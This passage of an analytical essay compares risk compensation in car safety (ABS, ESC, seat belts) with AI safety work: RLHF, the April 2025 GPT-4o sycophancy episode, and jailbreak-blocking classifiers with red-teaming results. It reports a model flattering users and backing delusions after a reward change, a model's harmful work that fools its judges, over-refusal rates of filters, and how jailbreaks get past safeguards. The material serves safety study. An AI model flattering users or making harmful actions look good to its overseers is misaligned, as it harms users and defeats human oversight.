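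ESC was an effectiveness gain because it brakes the wheels separately, which even a skilled driver can't do with one pedal for all four. ABS was partly a cost reduction, since it gave everyone nearly an expert's control of the pedal. Buyers also liked ABS, and from the 1994 model year onward at least 55% of new American cars had it, though no rule required it.

### The Munich taxis

Aschenbrenner and Biehl, in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, tested a prediction of risk homeostasis theory, an extreme version of risk compensation. According to this theory, people keep to the level of risk they accept, so a safety device that doesn't change that level will not reduce accidents in the long run. ABS was a good test case because it was still rare and had performed well in trials. One forecast was that fitting it to every car in Germany would reduce severe crashes there by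 10% to 15%.

Researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with and without ABS, and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. Random assignment matters because people who choose to pay extra for better brakes may already drive differently from those who don't.

Gerald Wilde, the psychologist who proposed risk homeostasis theory, describes the results in his book *Target Risk* (1994). The company's taxis had 747 accidents in three years. The accident rate was slightly higher with ABS, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Drivers with ABS caused somewhat fewer accidents but had more in which they were not at fault. Some of these may have happened because a taxi that stops unusually hard is easier to hit from behind. The accidents were about equally severe in both groups.

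The researchers then studied driving behavior in 1985 and 1986. They hid accelerometers in ten taxis with ABS and ten without, and recorded more than 3,000 hours of driving. Drivers with ABS braked extremely hard more often. Observers who rode as ordinary passengers on 113 trips found that drivers with ABS also took sharper turns, kept to their lanes less accurately and caused more conflicts with other traffic. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in certain conditions.

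These observations are better evidence of compensation than the accident rates. With 747 accidents split evenly between the two groups, chance alone could make their rates differ by about 15%, and an uneven split would make that margin larger. The study could therefore have missed a real reduction of 6%, which is what NHTSA later found for American cars.

Taxi drivers may also have had an unusually strong reason to compensate, since a quicker trip leaves time for another fare. Wilde reports that accidents fell sharply in a later year, after the company made drivers pay part of the repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with bad records.

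### What American crash records show

NHTSA could not assign cars at random, so it compared the same models with and without ABS. To allow for differences in how much people drove, it divided the number of crashes that ABS might affect by the number of comparison crashes, which ABS probably would not affect. In data from 1989 to 1993, cars without ABS had 431 fatal run-off-road crashes for every 1,021 comparison crashes, a ratio of 0.42. Cars with ABS had 463 for every 858, a ratio of 0.54. Fatal run-off-road crashes were therefore 28% more common with ABS, which surprised engineers who had seen the track tests.

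Kahane and Dang repeated the analysis for NHTSA with data from 1995 to 2007. The table gives the estimated change in crashes of passenger cars with ABS.

| Type of crash | Fatal crashes | All police-reported crashes |
|---|---|---|
| All types | −1% | −6% |
| Running off the road | +9% | +1% |
| Running off a wet, snowy or icy road | +34% | +13% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% | +8% |
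| At-fault collision with another vehicle | −4% | −17% |
| The same, on a wet, snowy or icy road | −12% | −37% |

The 1% and 4% changes are small enough to be due to chance. ABS clearly prevented many nonfatal collisions, especially on wet roads. In fatal crashes, however, an increase in cars leaving the road canceled out the drop in collisions with pedestrians and other vehicles.

*Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control* (Kahane, 2014) used a similar method to compare models shortly before and after they received ESC. Here, light trucks include pickups, SUVs and vans.

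| Type of fatal crash | Cars | Light trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Crash that begins with a rollover | −60% | −74% |
| Other single-vehicle crash | −31% | −45% |
| Both of these together | −38% | −56% |
| At-fault collision with another vehicle | −16% | −16% |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | −6% | +11% |

All of these changes are statistically significant except those for pedestrians and cyclists. The estimates are more reliable than earlier ones, made when ESC was mostly available on luxury cars and expensive SUVs. A 2011 estimate was that ESC prevented 47% of cars' fatal collisions with fixed objects, which Kahane considers implausibly high.

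The different results led to different regulatory decisions. Congress told NHTSA in 1991 to consider requiring ABS, but the agency shelved the idea in 1996 because crash studies had not shown a significant net benefit. In 2005 Congress told NHTSA to issue a rule on stability control, and it did so in 2007. Carmakers had already put stability control on 22% of new cars and 53% of new light trucks in the 2007 model year. The rule took effect in stages from the 2009 model year and has covered all new cars and light trucks since the 2012 model year.

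ESC needs the components of ABS, so the rule effectively required ABS on every new vehicle too. Kahane and Dang estimate that the two systems together prevent 30% of cars' fatal run-off-road crashes. This figure combines the 9% increase from ABS with an earlier estimate of a 36% reduction from ESC (1.09 × 0.64 ≈ 0.70).

### Whether drivers used up the benefit of ABS

A driver can feel ABS working in a hard stop and may learn to brake later or drive faster. Drivers have less opportunity to take advantage of ESC, because it acts only when the car is starting to slide, and Kahane notes that they often don't realize it has acted. If drivers compensate mainly for devices they can feel, that could explain why ESC did so much better than ABS.

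Some studies of driving behavior support this idea. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001) describes a track experiment by Smiley and Rochford with 80 drivers, half of whom used ABS. Drivers with ABS who had heard about its benefits and practiced hard stops drove faster than drivers with ordinary brakes, but those who had only heard about the benefits did not drive significantly faster. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes among taxi drivers* (1997) found that Oslo taxis with ABS followed other vehicles more closely, while airbags, which drivers can't feel in normal use, made no clear difference.

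The evidence from ordinary drivers is weaker. Mazzae and colleagues measured the speeds of 7,464 vehicles on four Ohio highways and used their license plates to find out which had ABS. Those with ABS were 0.4 miles per hour faster on average, but the difference was not significant once they allowed for the site, the road surface and the age of the vehicle. They concluded that ABS was not making average drivers less careful.

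This conclusion is somewhat too strong. Among vehicles going at least 66 miles per hour, the researchers found a difference between brake types that chance would produce less than 1% of the time, but they called it insignificant and did not report its size or direction. They also measured only speed, in daylight and mostly on straight roads, so they could not have detected drivers who followed too closely or took bends too fast.

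Many drivers also knew too little about ABS to rely on it. In an NHTSA telephone survey, 18% of respondents did not know whether their vehicle had it. In another NHTSA study, experimenters suddenly moved a foam car into the path of unsuspecting drivers. On dry pavement, 69% did not brake hard enough to activate ABS or lock the wheels. Most people may therefore rarely feel ABS activate, unlike a taxi driver who brakes in city traffic all day.

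Faster driving alone also doesn't easily explain which types of crash increased. It should endanger pedestrians and other vehicles too, but ABS cars had fewer fatal collisions with both. The largest increase was in cars hitting trees, poles and other fixed objects sideways. Fatal crashes of this type rose by 30% overall and by 85% on wet, snowy or icy roads.

### Misuse and panic steering

Another explanation is that drivers misused ABS. The pedal vibrates and the system makes a noise when it works, so some drivers may have taken their foot off the brake in alarm. Others may have pumped the pedal, as they had learned to do with ordinary brakes. In 1995 NHTSA, carmakers and insurers began teaching drivers to "stomp, stay, and steer". The increase in fatal run-off-road crashes then fell from 28% in the early data to 9% in the later data. If drivers had been compensating, the increase should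 have grown, because drivers who understood ABS better would have relied on it more, as they did in the track experiment.

Harless and Hoffer, whose work Kahane and Dang summarize, found that the early increase was almost entirely among drivers who had been drinking. From 1993 to 1995, these drivers had 64% more fatal crashes than expected in cars with ABS, while sober drivers had 11% fewer. Young drinkers and those with a history of risky driving did especially badly. They are the people most likely to drive more dangerously because their brakes are better, so this pattern fits compensation as well as misuse. But the increase disappeared by 1996 to 1998, and Harless and Hoffer suggested that drinking drivers had taken longer to learn how ABS works.

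Knowing about ABS may not be enough, however. TRL, a British transport research organization, found more accidents among women and older men in cars with ABS, even when they knew about the system. One possible reason is that younger men can press the brake pedal harder.

Another explanation is that ABS makes panic steering more dangerous. If a frightened driver brakes hard and jerks the steering wheel, a car with locked front wheels keeps going straight. With ABS it turns, and may leave the road or start to spin. On a wet road, braking uses up so much of the tires' grip that even moderate steering can start a slide. This would explain the sideways crashes and why adding ESC helps so much. But NHTSA's simulator and track tests found that excessive steering did not send many cars off the road, and Kahane and Dang concluded that the cause of the remaining increase was unknown.

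The comparison with ESC can't settle the question, because ESC is harder both to misuse and to exploit. It needs no special technique from the driver, and it directly prevents the skids that lead to many fatal crashes.

Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists are a better test of whether drivers compensate for ESC by driving less carefully. In most of these crashes the driver had not lost control beforehand, so ESC could have done little to help, and compensation should have made them more common. For cars and light trucks together, Kahane estimates a 4.7% increase, which is small enough to be due to chance. Drivers may therefore have compensated a little, but not enough to cancel the large fall in single-vehicle crashes.

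NHTSA's method would also miss compensation in the form of extra driving. If ESC led people to drive more, both the crashes it might prevent and the comparison crashes would increase, so their ratio would hardly change.

### Peltzman, seat belts and stock cars

Sam Peltzman's 1975 paper, *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, started a long dispute about how far drivers offset the benefits of safety rules. Engineering studies implied that American road deaths would have been 20% higher without the seat belts and other devices that the government required from the 1960s. Peltzman argued that the rules had not reduced deaths, because drivers had offset virtually the whole benefit. His figures over time suggested that fewer car occupants were dying but more pedestrians were. He had to estimate how many people would have died without the rules, using trends in factors such as income,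 alcohol consumption and the number of young drivers. A small error in that estimate could hide a real benefit.

Alma Cohen and Liran Einav could make a better comparison in their 2003 study of seat belts because American states made belts compulsory at different times. They found that greater belt use reduced deaths among car occupants, though by less than NHTSA had assumed. They did not find a significant increase in deaths among pedestrians and other people outside the car, which should have occurred if wearing belts made drivers more careless.

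A minority of drivers may compensate even when the average driver does not. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* used a year of national records from Israel and found more speeding tickets among drivers whose cars had certain safety systems. The link held only for drivers who also had parking tickets, which the researchers treat as a sign of a general tendency to break traffic rules. This is a correlation, so the systems may not have caused the speeding.

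The evidence for large compensation is stronger in NASCAR, the main American stock-car racing series. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) found that drivers raced more recklessly as their cars became safer. Pope and Tollison (2010) found that accidents became more frequent after NASCAR made head and neck restraints compulsory in 2001. Racing is easier to study than ordinary traffic because researchers know which drivers took part, what equipment they had and when they crashed.

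Trammell points out in *Notes on risk compensation* that a little more speed can win a race, which would explain why racing drivers compensate more. The Munich taxi drivers fit this pattern, since they gained more from speed than most private drivers and seem to have compensated more. But racing drivers and taxi drivers also know their brakes better than most people do, which may be another reason they compensate more.

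## Training language models on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the closest equivalent in AI to anti-lock brakes, which spread without a rule requiring them because car buyers wanted them. In RLHF, people compare a language model's answers, and developers train the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. Researchers who worried about AI safety did much of the early work on it, and it made chatbots better behaved and more useful. People in the field still disagree about whether it made AI safer overall.

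### How the training works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives it a lot of knowledge but does not teach it to do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time. When the researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments instead of the story.

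OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt. From these rankings the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. The scores predict people's choices:

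chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of three points 95%.

In the last step, the language model answers about 31,000 new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model can score far more answers than 40 people could read. But it only approximates their taste, so the language model may drift toward strange answers that score well without being good. To limit this, the researchers subtract a penalty:

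training score = reward − β · log(P_new / P_old)

P_new is the probability that the model now gives this answer, and P_old is the probability before this last step. With β at 0.02, an answer that has become 100 times more likely loses about 0.09 points.

### What InstructGPT gained and lost

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. The reinforcement learning for this largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3. Human feedback was therefore a much cheaper way to improve the product for OpenAI's customers than building a bigger model.

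Some of the improvement also counts as safety. In tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should use only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But InstructGPT also followed bad instructions more closely. When told to be biased, the largest InstructGPT scored 0.40 on an automated scale of toxic language from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. When told to be respectful, it scored 0.20 and GPT-3 scored 0.23. With neither instruction, the two scored the same. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user in training, and they warn that a model that follows intentions better is also easier to misuse.

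The training also lowered test scores, which is an alignment tax in the narrow sense. The table shows results for the largest models, with a few worked examples given before each test.

| Test (score out of 100) | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading and reasoning with numbers (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
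| Translation from French | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the results of the researchers' remedy. While training the model to score higher with the reward model, they also kept training it to predict text from its original pretraining data. This recovered most of the losses and hardly changed how much the contractors liked the answers. A stronger penalty did not work as well, and in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even raising β to 100 times its usual value did not restore the scores. The remedy helped less on the number test without worked examples, where the largest model's score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 and mixing in the old text raised it only to 15.2.

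Mixing in pretraining text also doubled the training time, so OpenAI traded some of the loss in test scores for more computation. It could easily provide this, because the whole run needed so little computation compared with pretraining.

### Why large models paid less

Anthropic found that the alignment tax depended on model size. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost ability after RLHF. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on tests without worked examples and did as well as before on tests with them. Programming ability followed the same pattern. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had already found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that simpler alignment methods did not reduce the performance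 of large models.

Bai and colleagues call the gains "alignment bonuses" and suggest that a large model can learn to behave well as one more skill, without forgetting others. But the gains were modest, and on the programming test a well-chosen prompt improved the original model slightly more than RLHF did. The crowdworkers who supplied the feedback had been talking to 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited large models best.

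The bonus did not extend to every part of the training. Anthropic collected two sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke harm, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful answer, so that the model could learn to avoid such answers. A reward model trained on only one set did worse than chance on the other, because it had learned that either helping or refusing is always good.

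Training on both sets produced a model that was helpful and much harder to misuse, but people judging only helpfulness still preferred a model trained on the helpfulness data alone. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted less in larger models. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, a tiny reward model became 7.4% less accurate at judging helpfulness, while the 52-billion-parameter one became only 1.5% less accurate. Some of the conflict came from the data, from which the model could learn what to avoid but not how to answer a harmful request well. Bai and colleagues still expect caution to reduce performance somewhat.

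RLHF trains a model toward whatever the raters reward. A developer with no interest in preventing misuse could collect only the helpfulness data and would get the more popular product.

### The dispute over the race

Critics argue that RLHF turned language models into a mass product and so brought more money and competitors into AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in November 2022, and by one estimate it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023. According to AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, the release probably pushed other companies to deploy, and Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023. One critic estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect.

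Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended it in early 2023. He thought the method mattered little to companies' profits then, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have found out soon anyway, at the latest when OpenAI released its next model. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

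The published comparisons count somewhat against his claim about imitation. Ouyang and colleagues' raters preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time over the model that had only imitated the contractors' answers, and Askell and colleagues found that learning from rankings did much better than imitation. But this preference does not show that customers would have rejected a product trained only by imitation.

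Another participant in the debate suggested that RLHF does little to improve good answers and more to prevent bad ones, which are what companies worry about before a release. The critics cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved aggressively toward users in February 2023 and which they believed Microsoft had trained without RLHF. This was a guess, and another kind of poor training would explain the behavior equally well. If the participant is right, though, RLHF was commercially valuable largely because it was a safety measure.

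The two sides disagreed less about the size of the effect than their language implied. Christiano accepted that $10 billion might be 2% to 5% of a year's investment in AI, broadly defined, and thought that this would bring powerful AI forward by a week or two. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks for ChatGPT as a whole. Neither had data that could settle the question. The critic worried more about a race between Microsoft and Google, which would make regulation harder, a harm that estimates of acceleration don't measure. In the race models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra competitors raise the risk of catastrophe even if nothing else changes.

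Christiano mainly argued that RLHF was a necessary step. Researchers can't easily study how a model might mislead the people who judge it until they have models that learn from people's judgments. More ambitious proposals, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, use the same techniques. Holding RLHF back would have hidden how capable the models were, and progress would have been more sudden once people found out.

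The critics' best reply is that this matters little if RLHF can't work for systems much more capable than their judges. In that case, RLHF would remove the visible faults but leave the dangerous ones, and everyone would feel safer. Christiano agreed that this would be a powerful objection if true, but he didn't think anyone had shown that it was. He also doubted that visible faults would push companies to fix the underlying problems, since companies could hide the faults with cruder methods.

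The critics also saw a tension in the defense, because if other people would soon have developed RLHF anyway, early work on it did little good as well as little harm. Christiano's answer is that his team built the method years before it was worth much commercially, which gave safety researchers a head start, while companies would have had it by the time they needed it anyway. That is plausible for the work up to 2020, but it is a weaker defense of turning the method into a product in 2022, when the commercial benefit was immediate.

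A different objection would hold even if RLHF had not sped up research. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that the method may have made some laboratories comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. Bai and colleagues' description of their models as more "deployable" than the originals fits this. As with any risk compensation, it could happen only if developers had been holding something back. Trammell advises safety researchers to prefer work that helps medium-capability systems more than the strongest ones, because it gives developers less reason to move to stronger systems. RLHF looks unfavorable by that standard, since it made small models somewhat less capable and large ones more capable.

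### The flattering version of GPT-4o

Human feedback improves safety only as far as people prefer safe answers. InstructGPT already made small mistakes after this training. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories instead of rejecting the question. It also answered that nobody could accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told the contractors to reward humility.

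Bai and colleagues tested how long they could train a language model to raise a reward score before the score became unreliable. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a language model with one reward model and used the other to score its answers independently. The two reward models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. Larger reward models were more robust. But both halves came from the same pool of crowdworkers, so this test could not reveal a mistake that most of them shared, such as a liking for flattery.

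OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter its users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the updated model praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it fueled anger and urged people to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

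The company had added a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives an honest answer 3 points and a flattering one 2, while the thumbs signal gives the honest answer 0 and the flattering one 2. The flattering answer then has the higher total, 4 points to 3.

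| Weight of the thumbs signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

Neither signal has changed between the two rows, and each may be useful alone. But training at the higher weight makes flattery more likely.

OpenAI's checks before the launch did not stop the update. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and trusted the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. In its first statement, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

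OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. In the test, where users judged single conversations, the less safe model looked like the better product. Once its flattery became a public embarrassment, making the model safer also made it a better product. OpenAI corrected the problem quickly because anyone could see the flattery and post an example of it. A model that gave slightly worse medical advice in a pleasant tone might have kept its good ratings for much longer.

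### Which risks the method reduced

RLHF was performance-enhancing safety for failures that users notice, such as ignored instructions, invented facts and insults. Training a model to refuse harmful requests makes it a little less helpful, so there RLHF was closer to a cost reduction. Ouyang and colleagues note that another team had already made language models less harmful by removing harmful text from their training data, with a slight loss of performance. RLHF gave developers a more flexible method with little loss of performance in large models. Developers still needed some other reason to accept that loss, such as their reputation, the law or their own concern.

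RLHF did not raise the safety ceiling much for errors that people can't detect. Crowdworkers preferred the answers of one of Anthropic's models to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, but Bai and colleagues found mistakes in the model's answer on the history of the word "gaol" that most readers would miss without a reference book. They conclude that people giving feedback stop penalizing errors once they are subtle enough, and they did not expect human feedback to be the best way to make models honest. The same limit applies to a capable system that does something harmful and makes it look good to its judges.

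Developers have since added other signals to human preference. By 2025 OpenAI was training its models first on ideal answers, some of them from existing models. It then rewarded answers for being correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and in line with its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. After the GPT-4o episode, it began adding tests for flattery to its release process. It also promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when users' ratings are good.

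Rewarding correct answers makes training depend less on people's taste where someone can check the answers independently, as in mathematics or programming. It helps much less with personal advice, which OpenAI says people now seek from ChatGPT far more than they did a year earlier. Such questions often have no correct answer to check against, and a reply that pleases the user may do harm months later.

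## Filters against misuse of language models

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get past a refusal with a jailbreak, a prompt written to trick the model into answering. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports a test of thousands of automatically generated jailbreaks on Anthropic's model Claude, in which 86% succeeded. Fewer than 5% succeeded when separate models, called constitutional classifiers, screened users' requests and Claude's answers. A second generation of classifiers, published about a year later, was harder to get past and used 3.5% as much computing. Anthropic now holds back its most capable models until these filters are good enough.

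### How the filters work

The filters mainly target universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject. A novice trying to make a chemical or biological weapon needs reliable help throughout, because the process has many steps and he can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Suppose a jailbreak gets a full answer 60% of the time, the success rate of the best attacker in Anthropic's first test. The chance of getting full answers for all the steps in a ten-step process is then 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This calculation exaggerates the protection, because a real attacker could ask again or look up a missing step elsewhere.

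Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about which content to allow and which to block. For example, the filter should allow explanations of high-school chemistry but block help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model trained only to be helpful then writes many examples of allowed and blocked requests and answers. To make the examples more varied, the researchers use software to translate them, rephrase them and disguise them in the style of known jailbreaks.

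Anthropic uses these examples to train two more language models. One checks each request, and the other checks Claude's answer as Claude writes it. After every word or part of a word, the second model estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate gets too high. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the filters without retraining Claude.

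### Testing the first generation

Sharma and colleagues first had people attack a prototype. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a jailbreak that answered all ten in even half the detail an unfiltered model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary requests, which made it far too strict for a real product.

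The researchers then improved the training examples and adjusted the thresholds. With the same rules, the improved filter refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic and stopped a larger share of the prompts that participants had used against the prototype. Most of the prototype's wrongful refusals had therefore not improved safety. However, this test was easier than the first because nobody had designed attacks against the improved version.

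Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of jailbreaks in the automated test succeeded against Claude without a filter, compared with 4.4% when Claude had a filter with narrower rules, covering only chemical weapons. This filter increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which could be due to chance. People asking about chemistry noticed the filter more.

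In February 2025 Anthropic let the public spend a week trying to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. For five days nobody got through all eight. Then four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 people who got through at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. They had two advantages over a real attacker: software told them whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic didn't update the filter during the week.

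The demonstration shows that more than 4.4% of attackers can succeed even if only 4.4% of attempts do, because attackers can keep trying and can share a jailbreak that works. The time it takes to find a jailbreak and how quickly the company notices are therefore better measures of safety.

The first generation of filters was an effectiveness gain for a developer that wanted its model to keep answering ordinary chemistry questions, though one willing to block every question about chemistry could already have been very safe. Sharma and colleagues also tried three ways of instructing a standard Claude model to act as the filter. All three let more attacks through, refused more ordinary requests and cost more to run than the first-generation filters.

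### Better filtering for less computing

The first generation had a weakness that more spending on the same design would not have fixed. One of its two models checked the answer without seeing the request, so an attacker could have Claude disguise a dangerous answer as something harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced both models with one that reads the request and the answer together. This was another effectiveness gain. It more than halved the rate at which attackers found serious jailbreaks, but the new filter needed 50% more computing, which raised the developer's costs.

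The researchers then cut the cost by checking in two stages. A small model screens every exchange and passes about 10% to a larger, more accurate one. The small model can err toward flagging harmless exchanges, because a false alarm leads only to a second check that the user never notices.

In the final system, a linear probe replaces the small model and needs even less computation. While Claude writes an answer, the probe takes the numbers Claude computes internally, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. In one example, a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each piece of text, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger model, and the system then combines both scores. This works better than either score alone because the probe and the larger model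 tend to make different mistakes.

In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half as much detail as an unfiltered model gives.

| System | Computing (first generation = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
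| Request and answer read together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage check | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The two-stage check cut computing by a factor of 5.4 while keeping measured safety almost exactly the same. Some of the reduction came from newer underlying models and better engineering. Experts working outside the reward program found universal jailbreaks for this version, but only with great effort and automated tools.

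The final system cut computing by another factor of eight and had the lowest rate of serious jailbreaks. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours of testing. But the counts are so small that, even if the final system were only as safe as the two-stage check, attackers would find one serious jailbreak or none about half the time. The improvement over the first generation is better established, since the three newer systems together had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the researchers changed the questions and rewards between tests.

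Some of Anthropic's own comparisons make the progress look larger than it does in the table. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 system, which had different rules. Compared with the first-generation system in the table, refusals fell by about a third, and they were slightly higher than in the two intermediate versions. Anthropic also puts the added computing at roughly 1%, down from 23.7%, but the 1% is for Claude Opus 4, a larger model, and any filter adds a smaller percentage to a larger model's computing. The 3.5% in the table is a fairer measure, and still a very large reduction.

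### Releasing stronger models behind the filter

Anthropic developed the filters partly so that it could release more capable models. Its policy in early 2025 allowed it to deploy a model that could significantly help people make weapons, provided that safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Anthropic hoped the filters would do this.

Anthropic first relied on filters for a release in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these safeguards are meant to make models harder to steal and harder to misuse for catastrophic harm. Some filters screen conversations in real time, and more powerful ones check for jailbreaks afterwards. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need this protection, but its policy required the safeguards unless it could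 show that the model was well below the danger threshold.

The link between filters and release became clearer in 2026. In April Anthropic gave only selected cybersecurity and infrastructure organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. The company said wider access would depend on building sufficient safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails".

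Fable 5's filters cover cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a filter triggers, a weaker Claude model answers instead. Anthropic also offers approved cybersecurity organizations Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity filters.

The broader filters interfered with more harmless work. They triggered in a little under 5% of sessions, while the system tested in December 2025 refused 0.05% of requests. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and an answer from a weaker model is better than a refusal. But the expense of computing was no longer the main drawback of filtering, and a major one was now that users in biology and chemistry got worse answers.

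Anthropic accepted this cost because waiting for more precise filters would have delayed general access to the model by weeks or months, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). By August the company had rewritten the biology rules and retrained the filter, which reduced switches to the weaker model on biology questions by about 85%. It checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful requests and research with both peaceful and dangerous uses. If the filter catches them as reliably as before, the change is a cost reduction. But it now leaves a smaller margin for error, and the announcement doesn't include attack success rates before and after the change.

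In November 2026, Amodei described a pause on general release that is to last until the misuse filters improve. Johnson reports that the pause delayed some launches. It is separate from the six-week delay in training the next model. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors did not seem to punish the company for holding back, though other news can also move a share price.

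### Whether this is risk compensation

Anthropic builds filters so that it can release stronger models. Such a release is also risk compensation, because the company accepts a danger that it would not have accepted without the filter. Whether people end up safer depends on what would have happened otherwise.

The filter clearly reduces misuse if Anthropic would have released the same model without it. But the company's behavior between April and June 2026 suggests that it would have kept the model restricted. A filtered public model gives many more people a chance to find a jailbreak than a restricted one does. Anthropic accepts this added risk in return for wider benefits, such as faster software development and medical research.

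Even with a filter, a stronger model can also pose more risk than the older public model. The 2025 filter reduced successful attacks to about a twentieth. If a stronger model attracted four times as many attackers and each success did five times as much harm, that benefit would disappear. The added risk is even greater if the older model knew too little to help make a weapon, because jailbreaking it would have done little harm. Anthropic's tests found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user substantial help in biology that he could not get elsewhere. Some people may already be looking for such help. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that the company blocked several accounts whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development.

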